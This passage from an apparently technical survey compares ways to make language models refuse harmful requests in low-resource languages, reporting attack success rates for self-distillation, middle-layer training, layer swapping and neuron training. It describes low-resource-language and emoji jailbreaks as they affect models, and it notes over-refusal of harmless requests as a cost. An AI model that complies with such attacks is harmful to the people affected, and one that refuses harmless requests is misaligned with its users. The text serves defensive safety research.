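The Swahili result therefore supports the data explanation, but the problem is more basic than weak refusals. Qwen3-8B struggles to write Swahili at all, and it may also misread it. In the published example, the unmodified model took a harmful request for a question about wedding money.

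The quality of safety data matters too. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a study of Hindi in which 40,000 carefully filtered translations worked at least as well as 200,000 unfiltered ones. Developers of a guard classifier for Singapore found that adding naively translated data made the classifier worse. Yang and colleagues, by contrast, got almost the same attack success rates with three translators. But they trained only in English, Chinese and Korean, which all three translators probably handle well, so their result is weak evidence that machine-translated Hausa would work.

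### Learning from the model's own English behaviour

Self-distillation avoids the need for example answers in any language. The same model plays two roles. As the student, it sees only a request in, say, Bengali. As the teacher, it sees the Bengali request, the English version and an instruction to reason in English before answering in Bengali. Training then makes the student's predictions more like the teacher's by minimising

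$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} w_t\, D_{\text{KL}}\Big(p_S(\cdot\mid x, y_{<t})\ \Big\|\ p_T(\cdot\mid x, x_{\text{en}}, c, y_{<t})\Big)$$

Here $x$ is the Bengali request, $x_{\text{en}}$ is the English one, $c$ is the instruction, $y_{<t}$ is the answer so far, and $n$ is the answer's length in tokens. $p_S$ and $p_T$ are the student's and teacher's probabilities for the next token, and training changes only the student. $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are and is 0 when they match. The weight $w_t$ is large where the teacher is confident and the student gives the teacher's most probable token a low probability.

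The student writes the practice answers in one version of self-distillation, and the teacher writes them in the other. Both versions did better than DPO in Swahili. On Llama 3 8B, which is better at writing Swahili, DPO cut the attack success rate from 69.5% to 53.3%, while self-distillation cut it to 4–6%, even with no Swahili in the training data. The improvement in Qwen3-8B is harder to measure because its share of unsafe answers before training is unknown.

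The teacher's own results are in effect a test of adding an English translation to each request. Without any training, the translation and the instruction lowered Qwen3-8B's average attack success rate over ten languages from 21.7% to 5.7%, and Llama 3's from 21.2% to 3.8%. The models evidently had safety behaviour in English that requests in other languages didn't trigger. MultiJail uses human translations, so a product that relied on machine translation would probably gain less.

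Qin and colleagues also tested which inputs the teacher needs. When it was given only the English request or only the instruction, rather than both, Llama 3's attack success rate rose from 2.0% to between 7% and 8%, and its average score on a multilingual knowledge test fell from 48% to between 30% and 35%. Giving the teacher a ready-made refusal instead lowered the knowledge score further, to 18.6%. They suspect that the student then learned a shortcut instead of the behaviour behind the refusal.

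The method can't make a language safer than the model already is in English. It needs a model that already refuses well in a strong language, along with good translations of the training requests. Chinese also worked as the strong language for Qwen3-8B, though slightly less well than English (average attack success was 10.7% with Chinese and 9.9% with English).

### Training at the middle layers

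Yang and colleagues' method, LASA, starts from the earlier finding that activations for different languages look most alike in the middle of a model. For each layer $l$, they computed two silhouette scores, one with requests grouped by meaning and one with requests grouped by language. They then chose the layer where meaning dominates most:

$$l^{*} = \arg\max_l\big(S_{\text{meaning}}(l) - S_{\text{language}}(l)\big)$$

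This was layer 14 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B and layer 19 of 28 in Qwen2.5 7B. They trained the small harm classifier described above on activations at that layer, then trained the model to use the classifier's output when it answers. This last step used KTO, a form of preference training on single answers labelled good or bad.

Comparing LASA with KTO alone shows what the middle-layer signal adds. The training data was only in English, Chinese and Korean, and the table gives attack success rates in two other languages.

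| Model | Training | Swahili, MultiJail | Bengali, MultiJail | Swahili, HarmBench | Bengali, HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | none | 46% | 39% | 58% | 65% |
| | KTO | 19% | 9% | 25% | 15% |
| | LASA | 8% | 5% | 16% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | none | 56% | 27% | 86% | 52% |
| | KTO | 57% | 11% | 73% | 28% |
| | LASA | 13% | 5% | 25% | 16% |

The largest gains were for Qwen in Swahili, where KTO alone did little or nothing. The added signal mattered much less for Llama, and it made no clear difference for Bengali on HarmBench.

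These results fit an action failure. The classifier had no Swahili examples, so Qwen's activations must already have contained information about harm that ordinary training did not use. The choice of layer also mattered. Llama's average attack success rate was 2.8% with the classifier at the chosen middle layer and 8.0% with it at the last layer, which was worse than the 4.4% for KTO alone.

LASA works less well when a request only hints at harm. Attacks written partly in emoji succeeded 3% of the time when their meaning was plain and 11% when the model had to infer it. The harmful and harmless training examples also came from different datasets, so the classifier may rely partly on topic. If so, a harmless question on an alarming topic could trigger it.

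### Swapping layers and training shared neurons

Layer swapping combines two finetuned copies of a model without further training. Shin and Hwang (2026), in *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety*, trained one copy, the "safety expert", on about 2,000 English safety examples and the other, the "language expert", on 70,000 to 80,000 ordinary instructions in Korean, Bengali, Swahili or Telugu. For each layer, they measured how much each expert had changed from the original model, as a share of that expert's total change. The combined model takes each layer from the expert with the larger share, or averages the two versions if the shares are close.

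Two automated judges scored the results on MultiJail. The table gives the average share of unsafe answers over the four languages, first according to Gemma 3 27B and then according to Qwen3Guard.

| Version | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 46.0% / 32.6% | 41.4% / 22.2% |
| Language expert | 53.9% / 37.8% | 51.9% / 32.3% |
| English safety expert | 24.2% / 16.0% | 41.3% / 21.6% |
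| Combined by layer | 31.4% / 18.7% | 38.1% / 21.5% |

Layer swapping repaired the safety damage from training on harmless data in other languages and made Llama safer than the original model. But Llama's English safety expert was even safer, and it needed no swapping or data in the other languages. A developer would choose the combined model only for its better command of the language, but the language training improved that very little. The Llama language experts scored about one point higher than the original in reading comprehension and two to three points lower in general knowledge and mathematics.

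In Llama, Korean benefited most from swapping. The share of Korean answers that Gemma 3 judged unsafe fell from 57.9% for the language expert to 12.8%. The Swahili rate fell only from 58.5% to 48.8% in Llama and didn't fall at all in Qwen3. Korean has far more text than Swahili, so this fits the data explanation, but the Swahili scores are unreliable. Gemma 3 judged 72.9% of the original Qwen3's Swahili answers unsafe, while Qwen3Guard judged only 27.2% unsafe. On a sample of 50 Swahili requests, Gemma 3 agreed with human labels 64% of the time and Qwen3Guard 70%.

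In *Who Transfers Safety?*, Zhang and colleagues studied individual neurons and also used them for mitigation. They looked for neurons that strongly affect a model's output on harmful English requests but not on ordinary ones, then trained only those neurons, about 0.5% of the model's weights, on 802 harmful requests with refusals, translated into several languages.

On MultiJail, training only the safety neurons lowered the average attack success rate from 31.5% to 2.2% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 19.9% to 8.8% in Qwen3-8B. Training all the weights was almost as effective, at 3.8% and 9.3%, so the main benefit of training only the safety neurons is that it does less damage to other abilities. Gemma 2 9B's score on a knowledge test fell from 79.0% to 12.9% after full training, but was 79.4% after training only the safety neurons.

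The choice of training languages still mattered. With English data alone, Gemma's average attack success rate on MultiJail rose from 10.9% to 23.5%, while Llama's fell from 31.5% to 11.0%. Translated data worked much better for both models, and it didn't have to include the target language. When Llama was trained without any Bengali, its attack success rate in Bengali still fell from around 70% to 13–15%. Sharing neurons with English evidently isn't enough to make English safety training reliable, but training in several languages can strengthen what they share and benefit other languages too.

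### Costs that attack success rates hide

**Over-refusal.** The main evaluations of self-distillation, LASA, layer swapping and neuron training don't include refusal rates for harmless requests in each language. All four report scores on knowledge or mathematics tests, which would fall if a model refused everything. But a model can answer arithmetic questions and still refuse a harmless question about medicines. The risk is greatest for neuron training, because every training example was a harmful request paired with a refusal.

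**Replies in the wrong language.** Safety training can make a model reply in a language other than the user's, as in the RefusEU experiments. Such a refusal prevents harm but may be useless to someone who can't read it. In self-distillation, the teacher is instructed to answer in the user's language, which should reduce this problem.

A repair can reduce a model's abilities most in the languages it is meant to help. After Qin and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B with DPO, its score on the multilingual knowledge test fell only from 62.5% to 61.6% in English, but from 36.4% to 17.4% in Swahili and from 30.6% to 13.0% in Yoruba. Random guessing would score 25% on these four-option questions, so the model had probably stopped giving valid answers to many of them. With self-distillation, the Swahili and Yoruba scores stayed within half a point of the original when the student wrote the practice answers,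 but fell by about two to three points when the teacher wrote them.

Translated English examples don't teach a model about local dangers. Lemofouet and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-OSS-20B, writing in Hausa, presented toxic local products as safe for people. They also report that requests combining several harms often change meaning in translation. CREST, which was trained on translated data, had an F1 of 56.8% on a test of culturally specific harms, compared with 86.3% on the standard English tests.

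Copying refusals from a stronger model can make a model easier to attack. Lemofouet and colleagues describe how teaching open models the refusals of OpenAI's o1-mini raised attack success by up to 16.6 points. The cause was ambiguous refusals in borderline cases, and filtering them out reduced the damage.

### Choosing a remedy for a new language

A developer who wants to add a language doesn't have to settle which explanation is right in general. The developer can measure three things in the model itself:

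1. **Comprehension and writing.** Ask the model ordinary questions and have speakers of the language check the answers. A multiple-choice test isn't enough. Qwen3-8B scored higher than Llama 3 8B on the Swahili knowledge test (42.7% against 36.4%), yet most of its Swahili replies to harmful requests were unusable even after self-distillation.
2. **Harm recognition.** Collect harmful requests and closely matched harmless ones, preferably written by native speakers, and measure how well the model's activations separate them. Test several layers, since the best layer can differ between languages.
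3. **Refusal.** Record the refusal rates for both kinds of request, count nonsense separately from harmful answers, and note the language of each reply.

The order matters because poor comprehension can make the other two results meaningless. The table matches the most common findings to remedies.

| Finding | Remedy to try first |
|---|---|
| The model misreads ordinary questions or writes badly | More text in the language, or a model that already handles it well. Until then, translate requests and check them with an English guard classifier. |
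| It handles ordinary questions well, but its activations don't separate harmful requests from harmless ones | Safety data in the language, including native examples of local harms |
| Its activations separate them, but it answers many harmful requests | Recalibration with a few dozen examples, self-distillation or middle-layer training |
| It refuses many harmless requests too | Harmless training examples that resemble harmful ones |
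| It refuses the right requests in the wrong language | Training examples with refusals in the user's language |

A language can have more than one of these problems. Self-distillation reduced Qwen3-8B's unsafe answers in Swahili to 6.7%, but the model still needs to learn to write the language before Swahili speakers can use it.

After any repair, the developer should repeat the measurements in the new language and in those the model already served. In Shin and Hwang's study, training Qwen3 on harmless Korean data raised its share of unsafe Korean answers from 10.7% to 44.6%, as judged by Gemma 3. A test of Korean ability alone would not have caught this. The retest also needs enough harmful requests to detect a change. A measured unsafe-answer rate of 5% has a margin of error of about 2 percentage points with 500 requests and about 4 with 100.
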